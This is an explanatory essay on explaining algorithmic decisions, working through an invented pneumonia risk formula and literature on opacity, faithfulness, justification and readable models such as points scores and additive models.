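# Explaining algorithmic decisions: what it means to understand what an algorithm is doing

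## The parts of an algorithmic decision and why it can be hard to understand

An algorithmic decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or that someone makes by relying largely on the system's output. Banks decide on loans this way, and employers sort job applications. Some American courts consider a computed estimate of whether a defendant will reoffend, and hospitals use software to identify the patients who need attention first. Software that gives clinicians predictions or recommendations about individual patients is called clinical decision support.

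People affected by algorithmic decisions often want an explanation, as do the doctors, loan officers, judges and regulators who have to rely on these systems or answer for them. A research field, explainable artificial intelligence, has developed to provide these explanations. But "explain" can mean different things. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, points out that one can explain the same computer through its hardware, its mathematics or its goals. All of these explanations may be legitimate, but most may still be useless to the person asking, so it helps to know first what there is to explain.

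### The four parts

Zednik uses the example of a bank that assesses loan applications. The bank starts with data on earlier applicants: their incomes, ages and home addresses, and whether they repaid on time. A learning algorithm finds correlations in this data and produces a model, the rule that turns facts about a new applicant into a prediction or score. Each fact the model uses is an input. To turn a score into a decision, the bank also needs a threshold, the score at which it refuses the loan. The process also involves people and rules. A teller types in the application, an officer in a back office accepts or rejects it, engineers maintain the system, and an auditor checks the system against anti-discrimination law. These people need to know different things. The teller only needs to know what belongs in each field and which number to pass on, while an engineer has to know how the system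 turns those entries into that number.

*Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022), a playbook for complying with transparency rules, calls for openness about every stage of an algorithmic decision because faults such as bias can arise at any of them. Amazon, for example, built a model to screen CVs and found in testing that it disadvantaged women. According to Cofone and Strandburg's *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), the model had reproduced bias that already existed in the industry. A perfect account of the model's arithmetic would have shown that women scored lower, but someone would have had to look at the history behind the data to find out why.

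The rules for using an algorithm's output matter as well. COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again, based on his criminal history and some demographic facts. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges continue using it in sentencing, provided that the score comes with written warnings about its limitations and does not determine the sentence (Rost, 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*). A defendant who knew every detail of the program but not these conditions would still not know what part the score could play in his case.

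### An invented pneumonia model

A small example makes the parts easier to see. The model that follows is an invention: no hospital uses it, and its numbers come from no study. Suppose that a hospital has derived, from the records of past pneumonia patients, a rule for predicting a new patient's risk of death in percent. The rule starts at 5. It adds 10 if the patient is over 75 and 15 if the patient has low blood pressure, and then 10 more if both hold. If the patient has asthma, it takes off 3. As a formula:

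risk = 5 + (10 × A) + (15 × B) + (10 × A × B) − (3 × S)

Here A is 1 if the patient is over 75, B is 1 if they have low blood pressure and S is 1 if they have asthma. Otherwise, each is 0. A risk of 20 or more triggers an alert to the ward. Half of the hospital's patients are over 75, a tenth have low blood pressure and a tenth have asthma, and these traits are independent of one another. Three yes-or-no inputs allow only eight kinds of patient.

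| Over 75 | Low blood pressure | Asthma | Risk of death | Alert | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 5% | No | 40.5% |
| No | No | Yes | 2% | No | 4.5% |
| No | Yes | No | 20% | Yes | 4.5% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 17% | No | 0.5% |
| Yes | No | No | 15% | No | 40.5% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 12% | No | 4.5% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 40% | Yes | 4.5% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 37% | Yes | 0.5% |

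Multiplication gives each group's share of patients. For example, patients over 75 with low blood pressure and no asthma make up 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 4.5 percent, of the total. The average predicted risk across all patients is 11.7 percent.

Because of the extra 10 points, low blood pressure raises the risk by 25 points in a patient of 80 but by only 15 in a patient of 60. Asthma always takes off 3 points, but this changes what happens in only one pair of rows. A younger patient with low blood pressure triggers an alert without asthma but not with it.

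The threshold also has a large effect. At 20, the hospital gets alerts for 9.5 percent of its patients. At 15, the same model would produce alerts for 50.5 percent, most of them people over 75 with neither of the other two conditions. Someone has to weigh the patients a high threshold misses against the extra alerts a low one produces, and an explanation of the formula does not cover that choice.

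### Where the difficulty comes from

Anyone who can add can follow this rule. Many real systems are much harder to follow, for different reasons. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"* sorted these reasons into three groups that later writers still use: deliberate concealment, technical illiteracy, and a mismatch between how the models work and how people think.

Even a simple algorithm can be hard to understand if it is kept secret, and secrecy can cover any of the four parts, including a simple threshold. New York City assigns children to schools with a matching algorithm that combines priority rules with random numbers, but it does not tell parents how the process works. Officials say that parents would otherwise game the system, and they also cite trade secrecy. According to Rost, the reasoning of COMPAS is also comprehensible in principle, and a reviewer with statistical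 training could assess it if trade secret law did not prevent access.

Law professors Cofone and Strandburg think the reasons for keeping algorithms secret are weaker than decision-makers claim. They argue that gaming is a serious danger only when four conditions hold: the inputs are imperfect stand-ins for what the decision-maker wants to know, people can change them, the change is worth the trouble, and it improves the score without improving the person's real claim to a good outcome. A pneumonia patient who wanted an alert could not change her age, but she could choose not to mention her asthma. The usual argument for trade secrecy, that developers need it to recover their investment, fails where a public body has already paid for a custom-built system under contract. Secrecy may still be justified in some cases, but the people who argue for it often benefit from not being watched, so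 a court or regulator has reason to ask for details.

Disclosure reveals what was concealed, but it may do little for a person who lacks the technical knowledge to use the information. Zednik builds on a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, for whom a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of the system that matter for explaining it. The same loan model can therefore be clear to the engineer who maintains it and opaque to the applicant. Giving the applicant the source code would not change that, because she needs an explanation in terms she understands or an expert to help her.

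The third difficulty affects experts too. Developers in machine learning choose the type of model, the learning algorithm and the data, but the training process normally sets the weights, which are the numbers inside the model. Developers can print out every weight and still be unable to say how one application led to one score, because the weights interact in ways that no one can trace by hand. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the number of connections, which can be too large for a person to understand in practice a system they are competent to understand in principle. Páez (2025), in *Explainability of Algorithms*, likewise includes designers and developers among those to whom a neural network is opaque.

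The pneumonia model's three yes-or-no inputs made a table of eight rows. Thirty such inputs, which is not many for a hospital record, would make more than a billion rows. If those inputs combined with one another as freely as age and blood pressure do here, no short formula could replace the table.

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, separate the question of what a model has learned from the question of how it came to learn it. To train a neural network, developers start with a set of weights and use an algorithm to adjust them repeatedly, reducing the errors on the training data. Small differences in the starting weights can grow into large ones, each adjustment affects the next, and the whole process depends on the data. Designers have full access to this process and still find much of it surprising. Because learning relies on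 these same features, Stein and Raidl suspect that some of the opacity will never go away. This is probably acceptable to a patient asking about one alert, but it is a bigger problem for a developer who has retrained a model and wants to know why the alerts have changed.

Complexity is a weaker excuse for not explaining a decision than it may seem, because it affects the model far more than the other parts. Cofone and Strandburg also note that the decision-maker chose the type of model. Even with the most inscrutable model, a hospital can say what it built the system to predict, which patients' records went into it, where it set the threshold and what staff do when an alert arrives.

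### Kinds of explanation

An opaque model, commonly called a black box, is one whose workings people cannot follow because they are secret or too complex. A readable model, like the pneumonia rule, is simple enough for a person to follow directly.

A global explanation, such as the pneumonia formula, describes how a model behaves across all cases. A local explanation gives the reason for the model's output in one case. For example, a patient of 60 with low blood pressure and no asthma triggered an alert because the starting 5 and the 15 for blood pressure came to 20, which was just enough. A readable model supplies both, since one can read the whole rule or work a single case through it. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), published by the US standards agency NIST, describes such models as their own explanation.

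An opaque model needs a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has been built. Suppose a vendor had sealed the pneumonia rule inside its software. An analyst could still enter a fictitious patient of 60 with normal blood pressure and no asthma, read off a risk of 5, change the blood pressure to low, and read off 20. She could then report that low blood pressure added 15 points for this patient. Many post hoc methods work in roughly this way. As Phillips and colleagues note, they often require no knowledge of the model's internals, only the ability to try out inputs. The analyst's report is correct for this patient, but if she told the hospital that low blood pressure adds 15 points in general, she would be wrong about every patient over 75.

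That kind of error is the reason to distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones. A faithful explanation correctly describes what the model did, while a plausible one sounds right to a person, whether or not it is faithful. For example, the patient of 60 with low blood pressure and asthma scores 17 and gets no alert. A doctor might readily accept that the asthma added a little to the risk but the patient's age kept the total under the threshold. This explanation is plausible but false, because the asthma took 3 points off the score. Without it, the patient would have reached 20 and triggered an alert. The faithful explanation is that asthma kept the patient below the threshold, even though this sounds like a mistake.

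Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that it is dangerous to confuse how convincing an explanation is with how faithful it is. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will offend again, together with an explanation that she takes for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, she may be worse off than with none. She can't tell whether it is faithful just by reading it, because someone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would hardly need it. Researchers have devised indirect tests of faithfulness, but these rely on different assumptions and can disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats the problem as open.

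Phillips and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision it explains. A model can be wrong about a patient even when the explanation of how it reached its prediction is entirely accurate. Someone who wants reasons why the decision is right is asking for a justification instead.

### The question the formula leaves open

The pneumonia rule isn't secret, it takes no training to read, and the table lists every case. But a doctor who studies it will still want to know why asthma, which makes breathing harder, should lower the risk of dying from a lung infection. The example is based on a real model from a study that found the same pattern in pneumonia patients.

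There are several possible explanations. Asthma might somehow protect people. Patients with asthma might come to hospital sooner or get closer attention there, so fewer of them die. Or staff may have recorded asthma carefully in mild cases and forgotten it in severe ones. The formula would be the same in each case, but it would be safe to treat patients with asthma as less urgent only if asthma itself protected them.

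*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) takes from Sullivan the idea of link uncertainty, the gap between a model and the part of the world it is about. Sullivan's example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which shows how divided neighbourhoods could arise from the preferences of individual residents. Everyone can see how the model works, but only evidence about real neighbourhoods can settle whether they divided for that reason. Sullivan also concludes that, with enough evidence of that kind, people can learn something about the world from a model whose workings they do not fully understand. For the asthma rule, the evidence would have to come from the hospital, starting with how soon its patients with asthma arrived and what treatment they got, neither of which is an input to the model.

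## Establish what a request for an explanation is asking for

The doctor who wonders about the asthma rule has already read the whole model, so sending her the formula again would not help. Anyone answering a request for an explanation first has to find out what the person is missing. People who work on the subject often skip this step. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), lawyers, regulators, philosophers and machine learning specialists all agree that explainable AI is important, but very few check what the others mean by it.

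### Four complaints

The computer scientist Ed Felten sorted requests for an explanation into four complaints in *What does it mean to ask for an “explainable” algorithm?*, a blog post for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. He left out algorithms that are simply inaccurate. If an analyst can follow an algorithm and see that its answers are wrong, the problem is not a lack of explanation.

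A complaint about confidentiality is that somebody knows how the decision was made but won't say, perhaps citing trade secrecy or security. Felten regards this as a legal and institutional problem, since nothing in the algorithm prevents disclosure. A complaint about complexity is that all the facts are available but the person complaining can't understand them.

An algorithm can also seem unreasonable when its workings are clear and supported by good evidence, but the result makes no sense. Felten imagines a credit algorithm that considers the colour of an applicant's socks, because sound studies have shown that sock colour predicts default even after allowing for other factors. The bank has hidden nothing and the correlation is real, but nobody can explain why it exists. When the complaint is injustice, the person understands the algorithm and thinks it is wrong. She may say that nobody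 has explained the decision to her, but she means that nobody has shown how it fits with law or ethics.

Confidentiality and complexity correspond to difficulties that Burrell had already described. But a model can be public and easy to read and still provoke the other two complaints. The asthma rule is a case of unreasonableness, because the formula is very simple but the doctor lacks a reason for taking off 3 points. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas similarly distinguish inscrutable models from nonintuitive ones. They argue that the two problems demand very different responses, although people calling for explanation have treated them as one.

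The complaints can also overlap. One of Felten's readers imagined a bank that favours people in green socks because they repay more reliably. If the bank explained this, everybody would wear green socks. The bank therefore has a motive for secrecy, but only because its algorithm relies on something easy to fake.

### What-if questions

Felten's most contested claim is that an algorithm's complexity can hide the big picture but not which factors might have changed one person's outcome. However complicated the algorithm is, he argues, one can always run it again with something changed, such as making the applicant a year older or giving them another $1,000 of income or one fewer conviction.

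The arithmetic supports him, at least for someone with access to the model. Even if the model has thirty yes-or-no inputs, there are only thirty what-if questions about any one patient that change one input, and 435 that change two. A computer could answer all of them in moments.

Readers doubted that the answers would be very useful. One pointed out that in some models a small change to the inputs produces a large and unpredictable change in the output. An applicant might learn what would have happened with an extra $500, $1,000 or $1,500 of income without learning what would have happened with an extra $501. Another reader thought that Felten had changed the question. He wrote that people want to know how the algorithm arrived at a particular decision, and that they expect a logical set of steps based on facts.

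A third reader, Peter Leppik, wanted explanations for a different purpose, to help people notice when an algorithm is deciding a case that it handles badly. He said that machines fail in ways that people don't. Felten replied that statistics can sometimes establish a system's accuracy well enough without anyone understanding its decisions, and that a system can monitor its own error rate and shut itself down. Leppik asked what one would do about aircraft and nuclear reactors, where a single failure is a catastrophe.

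This shows that a what-if answer may apply to only a few cases, though not that Felten's claim is false. Even in the pneumonia model, the answer about low blood pressure for a patient of 60 is wrong for a patient of 80. In a model that behaves erratically, an answer might not hold even for the same applicant after her next pay rise.

### Explanation and justification

Kevin Werbach, another reader, asked whether injustice is an explanation problem. People often know why an algorithm is unfair, as when a hiring algorithm learns from the records of a company that mistreats women. Felten agreed that asking why an outcome occurred is different from asking whether it is fair, but said that people use the word "explanation" for both. When lawyers say that a convicted person has a right to an explanation of the sentence, for example, they want a rationale based on agreed principles.

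One commenter thought that a judge's explanation is bound to be a justification as well, because fairness ought to drive legal outcomes. Felten asked him to suppose that a judge's bad mood, caused by a painful knee or a spouse who had just crashed the car, affected the decision. The judge would still give legal reasons and sincerely believe them, but they would not fully explain what caused the sentence. Felten still values the duty to give reasons, because it keeps judges focused on the factors that ought to matter. He thinks that with an algorithm, one can more cleanly separate what caused a decision from whether it was justified.

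The 60-year-old patient with low blood pressure and asthma shows the difference between a causal explanation and a justification. The causal explanation is that the patient's score is 5 plus 15 minus 3, or 17, which is below the threshold of 20. A justification would have to give medical grounds for thinking that such a patient can safely wait. The arithmetic is correct even if waiting is dangerous, and waiting might be safe because of a factor the model doesn't include, such as a nurse already at the bedside.

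Confusing the two can make a model seem more or less discriminatory than it is. *Transparency as design publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2020) describes a loan applicant who learns that the decision would have gone the other way if she had been of a different race. This looks like plain discrimination, but the developers may have included race to even out the model's errors between groups. A model that never receives an applicant's race can still discriminate through her postcode, and an explanation that lists its inputs will make it look innocent.

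Some ethicists go further and argue that justification is all anyone needs. Algorithms usually work with stand-ins for what matters. One American healthcare system allocated help to patients by predicting their medical costs, and because Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients, it underestimated their needs. A full account of how it predicted costs would not have settled whether cost was the right basis for allocating help. These ethicists would prefer a second program that justifies each recommendation using medical evidence and the patient's own values, even if the first program reached the recommendation in some other way.

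Such a program could make a biased system look respectable. Suppose a hospital sends alerts at a score of 20 for most patients but at 15 for private ones. The second program could write a sensible defence of whichever threshold applied, and no single letter would look wrong. Regular audits would probably catch the inconsistency, as defenders say, but auditors who find two thresholds have learned how the system treats its patients, and that is a global explanation. Justifications reduce a doctor's need for this kind of knowledge when deciding whether to follow a particular recommendation, but someone still has to have it.

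### Knowing the function, the code or the run

Even if a person wants to know how an algorithm works, it is unclear what she would have to know to understand it. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the machine and data involved.

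Creel's scientific examples show that people can have one of these without the others. Climate models grow as programmers add parts and patch them together with fixes that have no theoretical motive, until it is hard to say what algorithm the whole model carries out. Cosmologists, by contrast, knew which calculations two standard software packages were for, but discovered coding errors only by comparing the packages' results. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope carried high into the atmosphere by a balloon, corrupting the data in a way that nobody could discover by reading the program.

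This account is attractive because it fits the knowledge to the task. A doctor who suspects that someone typed in the wrong age needs to see the run and can ignore the code. Creel also applies run transparency to programs that predict reoffending. If police arrest members of one group more often for the same conduct, a count of past arrests carries that bias into the score. One has to know how the data came about to see this, since the algorithm and the code would look the same with or without the bias.

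Creel limits the account, however, to problems that trouble skilled people with full access, who can have a complete record and still not understand it. An engineer could trace a new image through all the thousands of artificial neurons in a network without knowing how much each one contributed, or why another network sorts the same images differently. She therefore rejects the idea that stepping through a calculation is enough. Following one path also reveals little about the rest of a program, especially if the path is an easy one, such as one that immediately produces an error message.

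The early medical program MYCIN had a related weakness, even though people had written all its rules by hand. Researchers at Stanford University built it in the 1970s to advise doctors on serious bacterial infections and the antibiotics to treat them. When MYCIN asked for a fact about the patient, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. She could also type HOW to see the rules that had led to a conclusion.

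William Clancey later tried to use these rules to teach medical students and found that the rules didn't include the reasons behind them. One rule excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight, because it can permanently stain developing teeth. A trace would show a student that the program had applied this rule to a child of six, but not why the rule existed. The program didn't contain the reason because the rule worked without it. Without knowing the reason, a student can't judge when an infection is dangerous enough to justify the risk of stained teeth.

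MYCIN's trace was faithful, complete and in plain English, so the usual remedies for opacity would have added nothing. *Seeing without knowing* criticises the tendency to equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. The student could see the system and knew how it worked, but she lacked some knowledge of pharmacology.

### Knowing the reasons, as with people

People rarely explain their own decisions by describing a mechanism. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues that we should not expect machines to do so either. It draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three ways of explaining what a thing does: by its physics, by its design, or by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires, which he called the intentional stance. If Mary stays at home on a Saturday night, we say that she overspent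 last week and is saving for a house. A full catalogue of her brain states would be a worse answer because it would obscure her reasons.

Zerilli and colleagues think that many proposals for explainable AI apply a double standard. In 2018, a UK House of Lords committee said it was unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system could give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. The committee was willing to give up some accuracy for this. No human decision-maker could meet such a test. Zerilli and colleagues quote a researcher who says a loan officer's decision depends heavily on the first few seconds and on how much the officer likes the applicant. Prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors in similar ways. Judges may also decide on a fair outcome first and look for a precedent afterwards, and the law protects much of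 their discretion from appeal.

Zerilli and colleagues conclude that the standard should depend on what is at stake, whether a person or a machine decides. For most purposes, a system would need to disclose only the main factors and how much weight each had, as a judge does in passing sentence. They also reply to arguments for treating machines more strictly. A supreme court, like an algorithm, may rule over millions of people. Nobody can punish an algorithm for its mistakes, but people need the threat of punishment only because their motives can lead them astray. The researchers allow that it would probably be reasonable to hold machines to a higher standard if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

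Their charge is hard to answer when the demand is to see every weight in a network, but weaker when the demand is that explanations be true. People often give false accounts of their own decisions, but that is a reason to check those accounts rather than to build machines that also give false ones. People can also question a loan officer about the reason she gives, and her colleagues can hold her to it in the next case.

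In a later paper, *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli addresses part of this problem. He accepts explanations that leave out most of the mechanism, and sometimes even ones that misdescribe it. He argues that people can often assess whether a decision is justified if the explanation has roughly the form of a reason and lets them track the system's behaviour. This standard still rules out many explanations. For example, anyone who said that asthma raises the predicted risk would soon find that the scores didn't match.

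But an explanation can match an algorithm's behaviour closely and still fail the person who asked for it. Suppose the explanation is that the pneumonia model sends an alert whenever a patient's blood pressure is low. This is short, sounds like a reason, and correctly predicts whether the model sends an alert for 99.5 percent of the hospital's patients. It is false for the other 0.5 percent, younger patients with low blood pressure and asthma, who get no alert and have the most reason to ask for an explanation.

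### Knowing the goals and the tests

A hospital can say a lot about an opaque model without tracing its workings or treating it as an agent. Loi and colleagues start from the fact that algorithms are artefacts. We explain a chair by saying that its makers wanted it to be stable and comfortable, and we can explain an algorithm similarly, by saying what its designers wanted and how far they achieved it.

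Their proposal, design publicity, would give the public four pieces of information. The first is the goal the system serves and the constraints, such as fairness, that it has to respect. The second is how the designers translated these into something a computer can measure. The third is how well the system performed in tests, and the fourth is proof that the operator applies the same rule to everyone.

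They illustrate this with a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. The goal is to prevent an attack without too much disruption. Suppose the vendor has translated this goal into maximising the percentage of correct identifications. The system then treats letting in a terrorist as no worse than turning away an innocent fan. Once the vendor publishes this choice, security experts can object that missing a terrorist is far worse. Others can ask who assembled the database of faces and whether the tests used good lighting, and nobody needs to examine the model's inner workings to raise these points.

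The asthma problem also enters the pneumonia model at the translation step. The hospital wanted to find the patients who most need attention, and it translated this into the risk of death among past patients. But those patients died or survived under the care they received, so if staff had always treated asthma patients promptly, the model would assign a low risk to people who needed urgent help. Publishing the translation would give a doctor the chance to notice this. Test results alone might not reveal it, because the hospital's own records would reflect the same prompt treatment, and a dangerous model could therefore be highly accurate on them.

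Design publicity is less useful to a person with a complaint about her own case. Loi and colleagues say that they take the standpoint of society. Someone refused a loan that she would have repaid learns that the system has a reasonable goal, makes a known proportion of errors and treats everyone alike. They argue that this justifies even the mistaken decisions, much as a fair procedure can justify an outcome that nobody would have chosen, and that an exception for her would be unfair to the others. As an example of inconsistency, they imagine a hospital that allocates scarce treatment by lottery but makes an exception when the head physician's son needs it. Their argument covers errors that come from the unpredictability of human lives, but not a refusal that happened because a clerk mistyped the applicant's income. She can't tell from the published information which kind of error she has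 suffered.

### Knowing how the model is tied to the world

When someone complains that a decision is unreasonable, the knowledge they are missing lies outside the system. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) warns that "explanation" in this field means an understanding of how a model works, not how the world works. Sullivan's idea of link uncertainty, the gap between a model and the part of the world it is about, concerns how the world works.

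She compares two neural networks that classify images and may be equally opaque. One detects melanoma, and she thinks it can add to our understanding of skin disease because plenty of evidence already links a mole's appearance to disease. The other supposedly identifies people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. It can't help us understand how orientation relates to appearance, because the evidence for such a link is missing.

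With this account, a puzzled person knows where to look. It explains why neither the pneumonia formula nor MYCIN's trace was enough, and which further facts would be. But someone has to know which link to investigate. A doctor thinks to check when asthma patients arrive at hospital only because she can see that the model takes off points for asthma. If the same pattern were encoded in the weights of a large network, general evidence about pneumonia would not alert her to it. So evidence about the world works best for checking individual decisions when it is combined with some knowledge of what the model relies on.

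### Whether understanding is the right goal

Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), doubts that there is a black box problem of the kind most writers assume. She argues that words such as "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people who demand interpretability mistake one possible solution for the problem. In her view, they ultimately want something else, such as fair treatment or well-founded beliefs, and there may be better ways to get it.

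Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, reviews the aims that Krishnan considers. One is to be justified in trusting a model. A good record may be enough for this, though whether it is enough is a very important question in medicine. Another aim is to prevent discrimination. Krishnan thinks investigators can do most of this by comparing outcomes between groups and examining the training data. Buijsman largely agrees, but adds that an explanation might still reveal a bias that the measurements miss.

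They differ more over what to do when a person and a model disagree. Krishnan suggests finding out which indicators each used. If a doctor and a model rely on different indicators and reach the same conclusion, each supports the other. If they rely on the same ones and agree, that is some evidence that the doctor is handling the information properly. We can test which indicators a model uses without following its calculations. Buijsman objects that this helps little when the indicators are the same and the conclusions differ. With two doctors, we would ask each for her reasons and compare them. We can't tell from a list of indicators who should become less confident. Even when the doctor and the model agree, it may be only because they share a bias.

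Buijsman also considers Robbins's argument that explanations are redundant. Robbins says that to use an explanation, we must know which considerations are acceptable grounds for a decision, and if we know that, we could write them into an ordinary program and do without machine learning. Buijsman thinks this confuses the ability to judge the grounds for a decision with the ability to write rules for making it. We can tell whether somebody has recognised a cat for good reasons, or whether he drives well, but nobody can write down the full rules for doing either. A doctor may likewise see that a score rests on something absurd without being able to write a better model.

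Krishnan's substitutes work well for questions about many people, such as whether a bank refuses one group too often, but less well for deciding whether to believe a particular output. Her more general advice, to name the purpose before asking for interpretability, applies in both cases and would prevent some wrong answers to requests for explanation.

### One patient

Suppose the daughter of the 60-year-old patient with low blood pressure and asthma asks the hospital why its software raised no alert for him. Her question first needs narrowing. Buijsman reports that philosophers widely agree that an explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?" He borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, whose three-year-old son threw his food on the floor and explained that he was full. This might explain why the boy didn't eat the food, but Lipton wanted to know why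 he threw it on the floor rather than leaving it on the plate.

The daughter may be comparing her father, who scored 17, with the man in the next bed, who did get an alert. If that man is 80 and also has low blood pressure and asthma, he scored 37, and the 20-point difference is due to age. If he is 60 with low blood pressure and no asthma, he scored 20, and the 3-point difference is due to asthma. The right explanation depends on which comparison she is making, even though her father's score is the same in both.

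Creel's distinctions are useful if she wants to know how the software got to 17. The rule gives 5 plus 15 minus 3. The code might contain a mistake, such as "75 or over" instead of "over 75", but that would not affect a man of 60. The run is a more promising place to look. Perhaps a nurse recorded asthma because he once used an inhaler during a chest infection. Without that entry he would have scored 20 and triggered an alert. The hospital should check this first, and studying the formula would not reveal it.

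Suppose the record is correct. If the hospital explained the decision by giving reasons, it would cite low blood pressure as the reason for concern and asthma as the reason for waiting. That explanation would be faithful to the model, but the daughter will want to know how asthma could be a reason to wait, and the hospital can offer only a correlation.

The design and its test results may reassure her more than they should. Patients like her father make up 0.5 percent of all patients. If their true risk of death were 30 percent instead of 17, the overall average would rise only from 11.7 percent to about 11.8. A test that compared the average prediction with the overall death rate would almost certainly miss this error, so she should ask for results for people with both conditions, though there may be too few of them for a definite answer.

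The evidence about asthma matters most to the decision about whether the daughter's father can wait. If earlier patients with asthma survived because staff treated them quickly, the low score was accurate for them only with that quick treatment. Using the score to let her father wait would take that treatment away. Krishnan's advice suggests that if the daughter wants to keep her father safe, he needs a doctor to examine him now, and the explanation of the score can come afterwards.

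### Who asks, and what would answer them

*The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (Cheon, 2025) identifies five roles in an algorithmic decision: those who develop the algorithm, those who make decisions with it, the managers who adopt it, the people it affects, and regulators. One person can have several of these roles. In medicine, for example, the patient is affected by the decision and also helps make it. The table applies the roles to the pneumonia model and adds a researcher, since some requests for an explanation are about the disease rather than the model.

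| Who asks | What they want to know | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient or relative | Why was there no alert? | The facts on record, the score, the threshold, and the fact that made the difference |
| Patient or relative | Was it safe to wait? | Medical reasons from someone who has examined the patient |
| Patient or relative | Who is responsible, and how do I object? | A named person or department, and a procedure |
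| Doctor on the ward | Should I act on this score? | What moved the score in this case, and the kinds of patient for whom the model does badly |
| Hospital manager | Should we use this model, and with what threshold? | Its purpose, tests on the hospital's own patients, and the alerts and missed cases at each threshold |
| Developer | Why have the alerts changed since retraining? | The outputs of the old and new versions for the same patients, with the data and code behind each |
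| Regulator | Does the hospital treat patients fairly and consistently? | The design record, error rates for different groups, and an audit of many decisions |
| Medical researcher | Does asthma itself lower the risk of death? | Evidence about when patients arrive and what treatment they get |

Most ready-made kinds of explanation cover only part of this. Zerilli and colleagues reproduce four styles that Binns and colleagues devised, using car insurance as the example. The first lists how strongly each factor influenced a customer's price. The second gives statistics, such as the 31 percent of drivers in the customer's age group who qualified for the cheapest tier. The third describes a similar customer, Claire, who had an accident the following year. The fourth describes what would have changed the result. In the example, the customer would have paid the lowest price if 10 percent or less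 of her driving had been at night. All four help with the question in the table's first row, and the list of influences would also be useful to a doctor. But none of them would explain to a customer why night driving should count against her at all.

*Explaining decisions made with AI*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, and the Alan Turing Institute, is broader. It distinguishes six kinds of explanation: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. Rationale covers why there was no alert, and responsibility covers whom to approach. The data explanation would help uncover a wrongly recorded case of asthma. Fairness and safety include much of what the manager and the regulator in the table want to know. The guidance is for organisations that have to explain decisions to the people affected, so it has no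 separate category for the developer's question about retraining or the researcher's question about asthma.

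## Explain the whole model: readable models and global summaries

A hospital manager choosing a model, a developer looking for faults in it and a regulator checking it for bias all need to know how it behaves across many patients. The hospital can use a readable model, or it can use an opaque one and summarise its behaviour. In *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020) point out that a readable model may predict less well than an opaque one, but it is automatically a faithful explanation of itself, whereas a post hoc summary may misdescribe the model.

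### Points scores and additive models

Doctors have devised hundreds of points scores, and criminologists have used them since at least 1928. A modern example in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* estimates the risk of a new arrest within three years of a prisoner's release. It adds points for past arrests and for being 18 to 24 on release, and subtracts one for being 40 or older. With two past arrests, neither under a local ordinance, someone released at 20 scores 2, a risk of 73.1 percent, while someone released at 45 scores 0, a risk of 26.9 percent.

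An algorithm chose these inputs and points from data. Cynthia Rudin, the computer scientist at Duke University who wrote the paper, describes such algorithms as searching for the model with the lowest value of

error on the training data + (λ × size of the model)

Size is the number of rules or terms, and λ (lambda) is the penalty for each one. At a λ of 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. The search is hard because there are so many possible models, but Rudin reports that specialised algorithms can finish it within minutes for a moderate number of inputs.

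A points score has to sort each input into crude bands. An additive model has a curve for each input instead, and adds up the heights of the curves at a patient's values:

score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(temperature) + f₃(asthma) + …

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The second formula turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, built a model of this kind for pneumonia. A patient with a score of about −2.2 has a 10 percent risk of death. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1 to the score, which raises that patient's risk to at least 23 percent.

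A doctor can read such a model one curve at a time and see, for example, the age at which the risk starts to rise. If the effect of one input depends on another, developers can add a term for the pair and draw it as a heat map. The invented pneumonia rule has one such term, the extra 10 points for patients who are over 75 and have low blood pressure.

### How a readable model exposed the asthma rule

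The asthma term in the invented rule comes from a 1990s project in Pittsburgh to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight ways of predicting which patients would die. The data covered 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, about 11 percent of whom died. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 of these patients, using up to 46 facts recorded early in the hospital stay, and tested them on the other 4,352.

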